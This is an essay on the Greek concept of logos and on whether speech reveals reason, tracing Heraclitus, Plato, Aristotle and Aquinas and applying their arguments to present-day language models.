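# Logos and the claim that language reveals a mind: accounts of reason and speech from Greek philosophy to language models

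## The word logos and four claims about speech and reason

*Logos* is an ancient Greek noun whose senses include speech, statement, account, ratio and reason, so Greek writers could use one word for both talking and thinking. Philosophers since Heraclitus have disagreed about how the two relate. Some have held that thinking is a kind of silent talking, others that speech is the outward sign of a mind, and others that a creature acquires reason only by learning to speak. For most of its 2,500 years the dispute concerned people and animals, but it now also concerns computer programs that converse.

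In January 2026 the historian Yuval Noah Harari made that case at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. If thinking really means "putting words and other language tokens in order", he said, then AI can already think much better than many people. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), Harari supports this definition by introspection, saying that people who watch themselves think often notice words forming sentences, and sentences forming arguments such as the one from "all humans are mortal" to "I am mortal". He replied to some critics who call AI "glorified autocomplete" that people do not know where their own next word comes from either.

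But Harari never said the condition was true. Later in the talk he observed that non-verbal feelings such as pain and fear accompany human thought, and that there is no evidence of AIs feeling anything. He also said that AIs "don't have a body or a mind", which is consistent with the claim that they think better than many people only if thinking doesn't require a mind. That claim therefore depends on whether the condition is true, which is an old question.

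### What the word meant

The noun comes from the verb *legein*, which meant to gather or pick out, and also to count, to tell and to say. English has a similar overlap in "account", which can be a set of figures or a story. Ferrari (1997), in *Logos*, connects these senses through the idea of taking the measure of something. A logos is the result, whether a sum, a narrative or an argument. For Ferrari, an uttered logos is therefore "never just words in a row". Greek had other nouns for mere strings of words. Dunshirn (2021), in *Logos, I. Antiquity*, reports a related point that Plato made about grammar. The smallest logos joins a noun to a verb, as in "Theaetetus sits", and only the joined pair can be true or false. So a Greek reader would have had to ask which orders of words Harari had in mind before accepting his condition.

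The oldest recorded sense of *logos* is speech. Homer uses the noun only twice, and in the *Iliad* Patroclus entertains a wounded comrade with *logoi*, meaning stories. Johnstone, in *On ‘Logos’ in Heraclitus*, points out that the *logoi* of early poetry mostly beguile or deceive their hearers, so the word had no special connection to truth at first.

Logos can also mean an account, a presentation of a whole matter so that it makes sense. In Aeschylus's play *Eumenides*, the goddess Athena says after hearing the prosecution that two parties are present and she has heard only half the logos. Plato used logos in this sense as a test of knowledge, holding that people who know a thing, and do not merely believe it, can "give a logos" of it. In his *Theaetetus*, the speakers consider defining knowledge as true opinion with a logos, the forerunner of the modern phrase "justified true belief", but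 they eventually reject the definition.

The Greek lexicon on Scaife ATLAS, a website for classical texts, cites Herodotus for the mathematical sense of *logos*. He wrote that the Persians honour other nations in inverse ratio (*kata logon*) to their distance from Persia. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates asks his listeners to divide a line into two unequal parts and then to cut each part again "in the same logos". If the parts have lengths *a* and *b*, and are cut into pieces of lengths *a*₁ and *a*₂, and *b*₁ and *b*₂, then *a*₁/*a*₂ = *b*₁/*b*₂ = *a*/*b*.

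Logos acquired the meaning "reason" last. Early in the fifth century BC, the philosopher Parmenides wrote a poem in which a goddess tells him to "judge by logos" what she says, and Johnstone takes her to mean the activity of reasoning. He finds the word used for a mental power only from the fourth century. By then Aristotle wrote of the "right logos" that guides good conduct, and said that humans are the only animals that have logos, which a translator may render as "speech" or "reason". This history explains how a Greek author could move between speech and reason without noticing, and why a modern reader has to ask at each occurrence whether the argument needs speech, reason or both, though it settles nothing about minds.

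### Heraclitus on a logos common to all

Heraclitus of Ephesus, active around 500 BC, is the earliest philosopher known to have given the word logos great weight. His book survives only in fragments, which scholars cite by number. In fragment B1 he writes that the logos always holds and that all things happen according to it, but people fail to understand it both before and after hearing it. In B2 he adds that the logos is common, although most people live as if they had a private understanding. In B50 he tells his audience to agree that all things are one, "listening not to me but to the logos".

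A minority of scholars, including John Burnet and Jonathan Barnes, think that by logos Heraclitus meant only his own discourse. Johnstone raises three difficulties for this reading. First, Heraclitus criticizes people for failing to understand the logos before they have heard it, which would be unreasonable if the logos were a speech. Second, his advice to listen to the logos and not to him would mean "Listen not to me but to what I am saying," which is odd. Third, where Heraclitus calls something common, he contrasts it with what is private, whereas this reading needs a contrast with what is false. Most recent scholars have concluded instead that the logos is a law governing change in the cosmos. But Heraclitus writes of hearing the logos, and no one hears a law of nature. Also, apart from Heraclitus, no surviving Greek text of the fifth or fourth century uses the word for a general principle.

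Johnstone proposes that the logos is the world's constant presentation of itself as orderly, which people may grasp or miss as they would the sense of a speech. This keeps the link with speaking and explains how the logos can exist before Heraclitus speaks. It also puts a metaphor at the centre of the doctrine, since this speech has no speaker. Heraclitus does compare perceiving the world to hearing speech elsewhere. In B107, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heraclitus* quotes, he calls eyes and ears poor witnesses for people with "barbarian souls". A barbarian was someone who knew no Greek, and so could hear every sound in a Greek conversation without understanding any of it. Heraclitus thought that most people perceive the world in that way.

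On any of these readings except the first, a logos common to all belongs to nobody in particular, and people reason well when they grasp it. The sense in a speaker's words may then come from outside the speaker, which matters a good deal for anyone who wants to infer a mind from speech.

### Ratio and oratio

Latin had no noun with the same range as logos, but it had *ratio*, for reckoning and reason, and *oratio*, for speech. Cicero used both in his treatise *On Duties*, where a Greek author might have used logos alone. *Natural Fellowship* (2013) quotes the passage in English: the bond of human fellowship "consists of reason and speech", through which people teach, learn, debate and judge, and which set them furthest apart from other animals. The Stoics, a Greek school, taught that a divine logos orders the world, and Latin accounts of them called it *ratio*. Latin translators of the Gospel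 of John used a third noun, *verbum*, for the logos that was "in the beginning".

Latin has separate nouns for reason and speech, so a Latin author could easily ask whether either ever occurs without the other. Greek philosophers could ask this too, but they had to add an adjective to logos each time. Dunshirn describes how they came to distinguish an inner logos, in the soul, from an uttered one. Cicero had both nouns but still paired them, asserting that reason and speech together bind people into a community. He does not say in that sentence which depends on the other.

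### Four claims

Writers have made at least four different claims, often without distinguishing them. The identity claim is that thinking is a kind of speaking. Plato gave its classic statement when he defined thought as the soul's silent conversation with itself. The evidence claim is that speech of a certain kind is a reliable sign of reason in the speaker. The formation claim is that a creature becomes able to reason by acquiring language. The social claim is that reason consists in speakers giving and asking for reasons. Harari's condition is a version of the identity claim.

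A person may hold any one of these claims and reject the other three. For example, someone may believe that all thought is silent speech in a language that humans have from birth. On this view, nobody needs to learn a language in order to think, and a castaway who had never met another human being could do it. Speaking aloud need not show thought either, since people can recite what they do not understand.

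A nurse who questions a patient waking from an anaesthetic relies on the evidence claim. Sensible answers show that the patient's reason has returned. The nurse may also believe that the patient thinks mostly in pictures, could think before learning any words, and would go on thinking if left alone on a mountain.

The formation claim can be compared to the way some children learn to add on an abacus and later add without one. A teacher might likewise believe that people learn to reason through language and can then reason without words or company. This teacher need not take fluent talk as a sign of reasoning, since a child can move the beads on an abacus without being able to add.

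The social claim is the hardest to hold without the other three, because an exchange of reasons needs speakers and speakers need a language. Still, someone could compare reasoning to signing a contract. A signature is binding because other people hold the signer to it, and examining the signature cannot show whether they do. On this view, talk alone, however clever, cannot show that the speaker reasons. Learning a language does not make someone a reasoner either, since a child may talk well for years before anyone holds the child to what they have said. Silent thinking, whether in words or in pictures, is at most preparation for the exchange in which reasoning takes place.

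### From speech to reason

Whoever infers reason from speech relies on an argument of this general form:

1. Only a reasoner can produce speech of kind K.
2. This thing produces speech of kind K.
3. So this thing reasons.

The argument is valid, so anyone who denies the conclusion has to deny a premise. It does not show that a thing that fails to produce such speech lacks reason, since that thing may reason well but be unable to talk. Philosophers disagree about what K is and why premise 1 should hold. If K is any string of grammatical words, a recording can produce it, so premise 1 is false. If K is a lifetime of wise remarks on every subject, premise 1 seems true, but hardly any human being satisfies premise 2. A useful K has to be more demanding than the first and less demanding than the second.

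Athenians faced this problem in their law courts. A litigant could buy a speech from a professional writer, a *logographos*, and deliver it from memory. Ferrari describes the unease this caused, since the customer gained a stature that was not his own. The jury heard a well-reasoned speech from a man who had not done the reasoning himself. Alcidamas, a teacher of rhetoric in the fourth century BC, in effect proposed a stricter K. He called speech "living" logos only if the speaker thought on the spot and responded to the occasion, and he dismissed those who worked from writing as people who cut and paste the texts of others. His K rules out the hired speech, because no writer can prepare words for an occasion that nobody foresaw. But he still relied on premise 1, because he assumed that only thinking could produce apt words at short notice.

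The four claims support premise 1 in different ways. On the identity claim, the premise is nearly true by definition, because speaking in the right way is thinking aloud. The formation claim supports the premise only for things that acquired language in the way that makes a reasoner, and that way still has to be specified. A defender of the social claim will want K to include more than the words, such as whether the speaker answers for them when others object.

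The evidence claim yields only a weaker premise, because a reliable sign can still mislead. Its strength depends on how much more often reasoners produce speech of kind K than non-reasoners do. If they produce it 100 times as often, hearing it multiplies by 100 the odds that the speaker reasons, so odds of 1 to 1,000 become 1 to 10. Under the strict form of Premise 1, non-reasoners never produce such speech. Long experience of human speakers suggests that the non-reasoners people have met so far very rarely do, but that experience is a poor guide to a new kind of thing.

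A language model is one example of that new kind of thing. It is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which engineers train to predict text. They split a large body of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feed stretches of it to the network, which assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the token that did come next. In symbols, it lowers the average of −log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁), where *x*ₜ is the next token and the others are the tokens before it. To generate text, a program picks a token using the network's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers usually train the model further to converse and solve problems, using sample conversations, people's ratings of its replies and problems with checkable answers.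 Many models also write intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought, before giving an answer. The model computes each new token from the text so far, including these steps, so the steps can alter the answer. If the identity claim is true, it is natural to call this text thought. A person who rejects the claim will want a further argument for calling it that.

The "autocomplete" objection that Harari mentioned attacks premise 1, because if predicting tokens is enough to produce speech of kind K, then something other than a reasoner can produce it. The objection works only if predicting tokens well does not itself require reasoning, and the description of the training does not settle that. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, by contrast, said that training on text alone will never lead to human-level intelligence, because "we need the real world" (Fortune, 2026). As a forecast,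 this implies that a model trained only on text will eventually fail at some kind of speech that people manage, and so fail premise 2. If no such failure appeared, a defender of LeCun's view could still say that the right words had come from the wrong source. The Athenian juror had the same worry about the litigant, but the juror could in principle have found the man who wrote the speech, whereas none of the many people who wrote a model's training text wrote its reply.

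## Thought as silent conversation

Plato arrived at the claim that thought is silent speech while discussing error. In the *Theaetetus*, quoted here from Harold Fowler's 1921 translation, Socrates and the young Theaetetus are trying to explain how anyone can hold a false opinion. Socrates describes thinking as talk that the soul has with itself, asking and answering questions, "affirming and denying". When the soul reaches a decision, "whether slowly or with a sudden bound", and no longer doubts, it has formed an opinion. On this account, an opinion is a statement that someone makes silently to himself. Socrates also warns Theaetetus not to assume that he is speaking from knowledge.

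The Greek for this kind of thinking is *dianoia*, and its result is a *doxa* ("opinion" or "judgement"). Socrates uses *logos* for both. Duncombe observes in *Thought as internal speech in Plato and Aristotle* that the word first refers to the conversation and, a few lines later, to the statement that ends it. Someone could accept that a judgement is a silent statement and still deny that any conversation comes before it.

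### A figure under a tree

In Plato's *Philebus* (trans. Fowler, 1925), a man sees something in the distance, beside a rock under a tree, and asks himself what it is. He may answer correctly that it is a man, or he may wrongly call it a statue made by shepherds.

Socrates goes straight from the question to the answer, but the steps between them are easy to imagine. Does it move? No. Would a man stand so still in this heat? He might, if he were watching a flock. Is there a flock? No. Then it is a statue. Each answer affirms or denies something, and the last one ends the inquiry. If the figure then moves, the observer has reached a false judgement by ordinary steps.

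If the man has a companion, Socrates continues, he may repeat aloud what he said to himself, and his opinion becomes a statement with only his voice added. If he is alone, he may carry the thought with him for a long time.

Socrates then compares the soul to a book. Memory and the senses write words in it, and a painter then illustrates them. Plato allows for mental images but puts them after the words, so the man first judges the thing to be a statue and then pictures one. People who think mostly in pictures would reverse that order, and Socrates offers no argument against them.

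### Why Plato needed thought to be speech

In Plato's *Sophist*, also in Fowler's 1921 translation, a visitor from the city of Elea wants to define the sophist, a professional teacher whom he suspects of dealing in false appearances. The sophist can defend himself by arguing that falsehood does not exist. To speak falsely would be to say what is not, but what is not is nothing, and a person who says nothing has not spoken. The visitor therefore has to prove that falsehood occurs in both speech and opinion.

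Plato's visitor begins with speech, illustrating the rule that a logos needs both a noun and a verb. Nobody makes a statement by reciting "walks, runs, sleeps" or "lion, stag, horse", however long the list. The visitor then offers two statements about the young man in front of him, "Theaetetus sits" and "Theaetetus, with whom I am now talking, flies". Theaetetus agrees that both are about him and that the second is false. The false statement is still about something, since Theaetetus exists and so does flying, which birds do. It is false because the speaker has attributed to Theaetetus something other than what is true of him.

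Plato's visitor can now extend this result to the mind, because he holds that thought and speech are the same, except that thought is silent. His argument runs:

1. Speech can be false.
2. Thought is silent speech, and opinion is its conclusion.
3. So thought and opinion can be false.

He treats "seeming" similarly, as a mixture of sensation and opinion, so a man can also be wrong when a distant figure seems to him to be a statue.

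Premise 2 is stronger than the argument needs. "Theaetetus flies" is false because it joins a subject to something that is not true of it. Opinions that do the same can be false whether or not they consist of words. Plato's visitor relies only on thought, opinion and seeming being "akin to speech" when he draws his conclusion. The *Sophist* gives good reason to believe that judgements have the structure of statements, but much weaker reason to believe that they are statements.

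In the *Theaetetus*, Socrates uses the same definition to reject a proposed explanation of false opinion as taking one thing for another. He asks whether anyone, sane or insane, ever seriously told himself that an ox must be a horse, or that two must be one. Nobody has, so if forming an opinion is talking to oneself, nobody forms the opinion that one thing is another, and the explanation fails.

This argument relies on an unfair substitution, as one of Duncombe's examples helps to show. Nausicaa sees a mule named Hemionos, takes it for a horse, and says to herself, "Hemionos is a horse." Socrates needs her to say "a mule is a horse", and he gets that sentence only by swapping in a description that she does not accept. Frede (1989), in *The Soul's Silent Dialogue*, similarly objects that people do mistake an ugly thing for a beautiful one, though nobody thinks that ugly is beautiful. Someone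 who takes the identity claim strictly has the best reply to Socrates. On that view, a judgement is a silent statement, so its wording matters, and Nausicaa never used the word "mule".

Frede traces many errors to haste. When someone mistakes a stranger for Socrates, the soul has, in her words, "rushed to its conclusion" without a proper silent dialogue. A more careful soul would have asked whether a snub nose and protruding eyes were enough to identify Socrates.

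### How much thinking the claim covers

Some thinking does not look like talk. Duncombe mentions that a pianist's judgements while playing have no obvious equivalent in words. Some talk also has no silent counterpart. A speaker can say ironically that Hector is brave, but nobody can ironically judge that he is. A student becomes a Master of Arts when a university's Vice-Chancellor pronounces a certain Latin formula, but merely thinking the formula does not confer the degree.

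Some scholars conclude that Plato was speaking metaphorically. Duncombe prefers to limit the claim to discursive thinking, which moves from some judgements to a further one. Neither the pianist nor the Vice-Chancellor is drawing a conclusion, so the limited claim does not apply to them. This reading fits the text, since Socrates describes a soul that questions itself until it settles on an answer. But limited this way, the claim no longer covers everything that people call thinking. It also demands more than Harari's condition, because the thinker must end up persuaded as well as put words in order.

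Duncombe argues that, for Plato, persuasion also rules out contradictions, since an obvious contradiction will fail to persuade some part of the soul. Aristotle, by contrast, treats inner speech as a monologue. He says that one can always object to an argument someone else puts forward, but not always to one's own inner argument. If a speaker argues that Achilles is running and is therefore moving, a listener can object that a tap may run without moving. The objection is bad, but the listener is free to make it. A solitary thinker who looks for a counterexample to a valid argument will not find one, and no one else is there to offer a bogus one. On Duncombe's reading, Aristotle bases the rule against contradiction on how things are, not on what would persuade anyone.

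Sudden insight is a harder case than the pianist, because it does end in a judgement. Socrates allows for a judgement reached in a "sudden bound", and a conversation may consist of one question and one answer. But some insights seem to involve no words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023) describes work by the psychologists Russell Hurlburt and Christopher Heavey, who gathered reports of people having a definite thought without being aware of any words, images or other symbols. A defender of Plato could class these thoughts as *noêsis*, or understanding, which Duncombe distinguishes from *dianoia*. The defender could also say that the thinker began an inner sentence and broke off before giving it a sound, as several philosophers the article surveys propose.

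*Inner Speech and 'Pure' Thought* (Kompa, 2023) adopts a definition on which inner speaking is any mental episode that substantially engages the brain's system for producing speech, at least as far as selecting words with their grammatical properties. The episode need not reach the stage of sound, or even be conscious. Many apparently wordless thoughts then count as inner speech. People can therefore no longer tell whether a thought involved inner speech by watching themselves think, which was Harari's method. They would need evidence about what the speech system was doing.

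### Which language the soul speaks

Plato does not say whether the silent conversation has to be in Greek, but one argument suggests that it cannot be. If a Greek and a Persian who knows no Greek both look at the distant figure and decide that it is a man, they seem to have made the same judgement. The Persian could not have made that judgement if it were a Greek sentence, so the inner sentence must belong to a universal mental language, of the kind Augustine later defended.

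Gacea (2019), in *Plato and the "Internal Dialogue"*, rejects this common reading of Plato. Gacea argues that scholars have obscured Plato's meaning by treating it as self-evident, by assuming he had in mind an immaterial and universal language of thought, and by importing a Christian and modern idea of a private inner space. Gacea instead connects thinking with breathing and describes it as the "coming-together" of several voices in a "microcommunity".

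The dialogues give this objection some support. In the *Sophist*, the visitor's only distinction between speech and thought is that speech flows out of the soul through the mouth. In the *Philebus*, the man repeats to his companion what he had already said to himself, and Socrates never mentions translation. Kompa also thinks Plato assumed that thought takes place in a natural language, one that people learn, such as Greek.

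The case of the Greek and the Persian doesn't require a universal language either. Two silent statements can mean the same thing in different words, just as "Cats are animals" and its French translation do. The most natural reading is that a Greek thinks in Greek, although this has the awkward consequence that a child who has not yet learned to talk cannot form a judgement.

### The regress

Another difficulty arises whichever language the soul speaks. When someone says "It is a statue" to the man on the road, he has to understand the words, and understanding seems to be a kind of thinking. Suppose, then, that:

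1. All thinking is inner speech.
2. Inner speech is thinking only if the thinker understands it.
3. Understanding a sentence is a further piece of thinking.

The man thinks that the figure is a statue by silently saying so. By premises 2 and 3, he must do further thinking to understand what he said. By premise 1, that thinking is another silent sentence, which he must also understand, and so on without end. He could therefore never finish thinking that the figure is a statue.

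Kompa raises a similar problem about how inner speech starts. On common models, a speaker begins with an intention to convey something. If the speaker had to put that intention into inner words, those words would need an earlier intention, and so on. In *Inner Speech, Speech Acts, and the Metaphysics of Language*, Munroe doubts that the usual assumptions about speakers' intentions apply to inner speech.

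One could try to stop the regress by positing a mental language, whose sentences a thinker would not have to translate into anything else. Kompa replies that defenders of such a language would still have to explain how its sentences arise. It is better to deny premise 3. The man's understanding of "It is a statue" may consist in what he is now ready to do. He stops waving, expects to find the figure there tomorrow, and would say no if asked whether it was hungry. He can be ready for all this without saying a second sentence to himself.

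Kompa retells an example from the philosopher Keith Frankish that shows how such a conversation could work. A man invited to a party silently asks himself whether he wants to go. It occurs to him that Henry will be there, so he asks himself whether he wants to meet him. He realises that Henry will want to talk about the budget cuts, and decides to stay at home. The man puts his questions into words, but largely automatic processes, such as prediction, supply much of what comes next. This is compatible with Plato's image of the book, in which memory and the senses do the writing.

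But if those processes count as thinking, premise 1 is also false, and the identity claim does not hold for all thought. Kompa accepts this and claims only that some thinking is inner speaking. Plato can keep his account of how a person questions himself and settles on a judgement, provided he admits that this depends on much that the person never puts into words.

### Words that answer back

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, in Fowler's 1914 translation, Socrates complains that written words cannot take part in a conversation. He compares them to painted figures, which look alive but stay silent when questioned. Written words, he says, seem to speak "as if they had intelligence", but always give the same reply. They reach readers who understand them and readers who have no interest in them alike, and when abused, they need their father, the author, to help them. Socrates prefers a word "written with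 intelligence in the mind of the learner", which can defend itself and knows when to be silent. This standard is close to the one Alcidamas set for living speech.

Plato made this complaint about writing in a written dialogue. Sutherland (2023), in *Plato's Prescription*, reads the contradiction as deliberate, meant to draw readers into the dialogue and make them reflect on their own part in it. On this view, readers must supply the questioning that a written text cannot.

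If a user asks what a sentence in a language model's reply meant, the model can generate an explanation, a defence or a retraction, so the complaint that writing gives the same answer every time no longer applies. The complaint that writing reaches everyone alike is also weaker, because a model's reply depends on what the user has written, and developers train many models to decline some requests. A model's chain of thought may also take the form of questions, answers and corrections.

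Socrates's demand that words have a father is harder to dismiss. He wanted words to come from someone who knew, and he treated the ability to defend them as a sign that they did. But a system that can defend either side of a question on request may produce a good defence without holding any view. Socrates's account of opinion suggests a better test. In Duncombe's translation, a soul has reached a judgement when it "says the same thing and does not hesitate". The words on a scroll also stay the same, but only because no objection can change them. A questioner could therefore put both good and bad objections to a model and see whether only the good ones changed its answer. If both kinds did, the model would have replied without having settled on anything. If only the good ones did, it would have behaved as a soul with a judgement behaves, though the questioner would have seen only its replies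 and not the silent conversation Socrates described.

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells an Egyptian story about the invention of writing, and Phaedrus objects that Socrates makes up such stories easily. Socrates answers that people in earlier times were content to listen to an oak or a rock, provided it told the truth, whereas Phaedrus may care who is speaking. That is a good reason to believe a true statement whatever its source, but people could believe the oak without supposing that it had reached its answer by questioning itself.

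## Voice, speech and the rational soul

Aristotle would have said that neither the oak nor the rock has a voice, because a voice requires both a soul and breath. A rock has no soul. An oak has one, in his view, because it feeds and grows, but it does not breathe. This definition of voice comes from *De Anima* ("On the Soul"), a treatise of about 350 BC, quoted here in J. A. Smith's translation. It is one step in an account that starts with noise and ends, in other works, with speech.

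### From noise to speech

For Aristotle, a sound needs two solid bodies that strike each other and the air. Bronze rings when struck, but wool makes no sound. Voice is the sound an animal makes when it drives the air it has breathed in against its windpipe. People said the fish in the river Achelous had voices, but Aristotle answers that these fish make their noise with the gills or some similar organ. A cough uses breath but is not voice, because whatever strikes the air must have a soul, and an act of imagination must accompany the blow, "for voice is a sound with a meaning".

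Aristotle counts a sound as voice only if it comes from something with a soul, so the "voice" of a flute is a metaphor, even though its notes differ in pitch, length and timbre as vocal sounds do. By this definition, a loudspeaker that reads out a computer's reply has no voice either, however human it sounds. The reply could still be speech, since people also converse by letter, without using their voices.

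Aristotle distinguishes voice from logos in a passage of the *Politics* that the linguists Giannakidou and Mari (2024) quote at length in *The Human and the Mechanical*. Other animals use their voices to signal pain and pleasure to one another. Only humans have logos, which serves "to indicate the advantageous and the harmful", and so also the right and the wrong. A dog can yelp to signal that a kick hurt, but only a speaker can say that the kick was unjust, or that it helped the dog by driving it away from a snake. Aristotle thinks that a shared sense of such things makes a household or a city, which is why he calls humans more political than bees.

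So logos differs from voice in what it can be about. A placard can carry the statement that a war is unjust, so that difference alone is no test of reason. Aristotle also requires the speaker to perceive the injustice. He may have thought that perception of the advantageous comes before speech. Cagnoli Fiecconi (2016), in *Ethics for Rational Animals*, argues that in Aristotle's view bees and ants can already perceive what is advantageous, because they have better memories than animals that live scattered. On that reading, a bee can perceive something useful but cannot state it.

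In *On Interpretation*, Aristotle writes that spoken words are symbols of "mental experience" and written words are symbols of spoken ones. Sounds and letters differ between peoples, he says, but the experiences are the same for everyone, and so are the things they resemble. Modrak (2009) uses a more literal translation of the Greek, "affections of the soul". She calls the passage Aristotle's only explicit attempt to define meaning. Medieval philosophers drew on it for their theories of a mental language.

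Aristotle explains in this passage how words in general come to express what souls undergo, but he does not show that an affection of the soul lies behind each string of words. Although the passage seems to support the evidence claim, since a hearer who knows what a word is a sign of can infer something about the soul that produced it, a symbol works by convention, and the convention holds whether or not this speaker is in the state the word stands for. The word "pain" still means pain on a blank hospital form. Aristotle's account therefore does not show that an affection of the soul lies behind a chatbot's text, which consists of symbols for spoken words that nobody spoke.

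### The soul as the form of a living body

Aristotle says that voice needs a soul, by which he means "the form of a natural body having life potentially within it", not a separate spirit that operates the body. A thing's form is what makes it the kind of thing it is. If an axe were a living thing, its soul would be whatever makes it an axe, and if an eye were an animal, its soul would be sight. The eye of a statue is an eye only in name, because it cannot see. He thinks it is as pointless to ask whether soul and body are one as to ask whether wax and its shape are one.

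Aristotle calls the soul a "first" actuality, which he explains by the difference between having knowledge and using it. A geometer who is asleep still knows geometry. In the same way, a sleeping person still has a soul, even while neither talking nor thinking.

Living things differ in their powers. Plants can feed, grow and reproduce. Animals can also perceive, at least by touch, and whatever perceives feels pleasure and pain and so has desires. Many animals can also move about, and humans can think. Aristotle compares these powers to a series of geometric figures in which each contains the one before it, as a square potentially contains a triangle. Among mortal beings, those that can calculate have all the other powers too. Later philosophers in his tradition use "rational soul" to mean the power of thought in a living body that also feeds and perceives.

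In a passage discussed by Gabbe (2015) in *Aristotle on the Metaphysics of Emotions*, Aristotle says it is better to say that a human being feels pity, learns or thinks by means of the soul than to say that the soul itself does these things. He compares calling the soul angry to saying that it weaves or builds houses.

### Whether "has logos" means has language

Translators disagree about what Aristotle means when he says that other animals lack logos. Cagnoli Fiecconi reports that Hicks and Hamlyn chose "reason", Moss suggests "speech", and Polansky left the word in Greek.

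In the third book of *De Anima*, Aristotle argues that other animals have no beliefs, although many of them have imagination. He reasons that anyone who believes something is convinced of it, that conviction comes from persuasion, and that persuasion needs logos, which other animals lack. Several ancient authors rejected his conclusion and argued that animals can reason.

Cagnoli Fiecconi uses Aristotle's *Rhetoric* to explain what a creature must be able to do to be open to persuasion. In one of Aristotle's examples, Aesop tries to stop the people of Samos from killing a rich politician who has stolen from the treasury. He tells them about a fox that refuses to have the fleas removed from her wounds because these fleas are full, and hungry ones would replace them and drink the blood she has left. The fable persuades the Samians only if they see the general principle, that a satisfied thief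 takes less than a hungry one, and apply it to the politician. On this account, having logos requires grasping universal reasons for a conclusion. A dog listening to Aesop would hear only his voice, even though it may be able to work out how to reach its food.

A passage in *De Sensu*, Aristotle's short treatise on the senses, suggests translating logos as "speech". Aristotle says that sight brings more information but hearing indirectly contributes more to intelligence, because people learn from logos by hearing it. Logos consists of words, and each word is a symbol. He concludes that people blind from birth are more intelligent than people deaf from birth. The translation on IntraText, an online library, has "rational discourse" for logos here, while Sententiae Antiquae's *What Makes us More Human, Hearing or Seeing?* (2019) has "speech". "Speech" is surely better, since a capacity to reason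 can't be heard.

Aristotle's comparison also requires speech and understanding to be distinct. He ranks deaf people lower in intelligence but does not deny that they have any, so on his account they understand something without having heard a word. Speech helps intelligence grow, a mild version of the formation claim. His ranking depends on the assumption that words must be heard, but sign languages also have words, each of them a symbol, and a deaf child can learn them by sight.

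"Has logos" means "has reason" in the argument about belief, while in *De Sensu* logos is plainly speech. In the *Politics* it has to mean both, because Aristotle is describing creatures that perceive what is just and tell one another about it. Many later writers credit him with defining the human being as the "animal having logos", but the phrase is safer as a summary of his view than as a quotation. In the *Politics* he writes that humans alone among the animals have logos, which could be true without being a definition, just as only humans cook. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he applies "having logos" to one part of the soul, in contrast to a part that lacks it.

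### An intellect without an organ

Aristotle also uses the word *nous*, usually translated "intellect" or "mind". In its broad sense it is whatever the soul thinks and judges with, and in a narrower sense it is the grasp of what something is. A geometer who understands what a diagonal is has not yet asserted anything, so cannot be wrong. Error becomes possible when the geometer combines "diagonal" with "incommensurate", and stating or arguing for that combination requires a logos. Reasoning has to start from something grasped without deduction, and McCready-Flora (2011), in *Belief and Rational Cognition in Aristotle*, describes nous in the narrower sense as understanding of the first principles from which scientific deduction proceeds.

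Sight needs an eye, but Aristotle argues that the intellect has no organ:

1. The intellect can think about everything.
2. A nature of its own would get in the way of what it takes in.
3. A bodily organ would give it such a nature, for instance by making it warm or cold.
4. So the intellect has no bodily organ.

His account of taste shows why premise 2 might seem plausible. Sick people find everything bitter, he says, because their tongues are already covered in bitter moisture. He also observes that a loud noise leaves people less able to hear faint sounds, whereas thinking about something highly intelligible leaves them better able to think about easier things. This is true of a student who has just understood a hard proof, though less so if hours of work on it have left the student tired.

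The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas worked through the treatise passage by passage in his *Commentary on Aristotle's De Anima* (translated 1951). He gives his own version of the argument in his *Summa Theologiae*, part I, question 75. Humans can know the natures of all bodies, he argues, and the intellect could not do this if it had the nature of any particular body. He repeats the example of the bitter tongue. He adds that using a bodily organ would also prevent such knowledge, since a liquid in a coloured glass seems to have the colour of the glass. Whatever acts without a body can exist without one, so he concludes that the human soul can survive death. In a later article he argues from universals. The intellect grasps what a stone is in general, whereas anything made of matter could only take in the form of this or that stone.

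The main objection is to premise 2. Representing a quality does not usually require being free of it, although a bitter coating on the tongue may impair taste. Black ink can spell "black" as easily as "white", and a thermometer measures temperature while having a temperature of its own. A warm, grey brain might likewise be able to think about warmth and greyness. There is a similar reply to the argument from universals. The word "stone" applies to every stone, even though each printed copy of the word is a particular patch of ink.

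A follower of Aquinas can answer that ink represents things only to a reader. For both Aquinas and Aristotle, to understand a thing is to take on its form without its matter, which a mark on paper does not do. This defence is consistent, but it makes the argument depend on their theory of knowledge. A person who thinks the mind represents things in some other way gets no reason from the argument to believe that it lacks an organ.

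The human intellect depends on the body even though it has no organ. Aristotle writes that "the soul never thinks without an image", and images are left over from the activity of the senses. Aquinas says that the intellect needs images as something to work on, as sight needs colours, and not as an instrument. Aristotle was less settled about the body's role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Psychology*, he doubted that the intellect involves the body in the way that anger and joy do, and so denied that the natural scientist could study the whole soul.

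### The Vatican on artificial intelligence

*Antiqua et Nova*, issued by two Vatican departments in January 2025, applies this tradition to AI. It says that AI has "sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but not the ability to think". It objects that AI researchers count a machine as intelligent if it gives the responses associated with a human intellect, regardless of how it produces them. It holds that human intelligence, by contrast, belongs to the whole person. This view is close to Aristotle's remark that the human being thinks by means of the soul.

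*Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's 2025 note on artificial intelligence, takes from Aquinas a distinction between *intellectus*, the intuitive grasp of a truth, and *ratio*, the step-by-step process that leads to a judgement. Both are ways one intelligence works, and the first is the foundation of the second. The pair resembles nous and logos. A critic of AI could use the distinction to argue that a language model produces the steps of reasoning without grasping the truth, but the note emphasizes the body more. People develop their intelligence through sensation, emotion, illness and company, whereas AI lacks a physical body and learns from recorded data.

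Followers of Aquinas can consistently fault a machine for lacking a body, even though he argued that the intellect uses no bodily organ, because he also held that people have to get their images from living senses. But requiring bodily experience and requiring an immaterial intellect lead to different predictions. A robot with sensors and a long history might partly overcome a lack of bodily experience, but if thinking requires an immaterial intellect, no robot will ever think unless it somehow has one. The Vatican document says that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, which suggests that the obstacle is a lack of bodily experience, but it also calls AI's limitations inherent, which suggests that the obstacle is the lack of an immaterial intellect.

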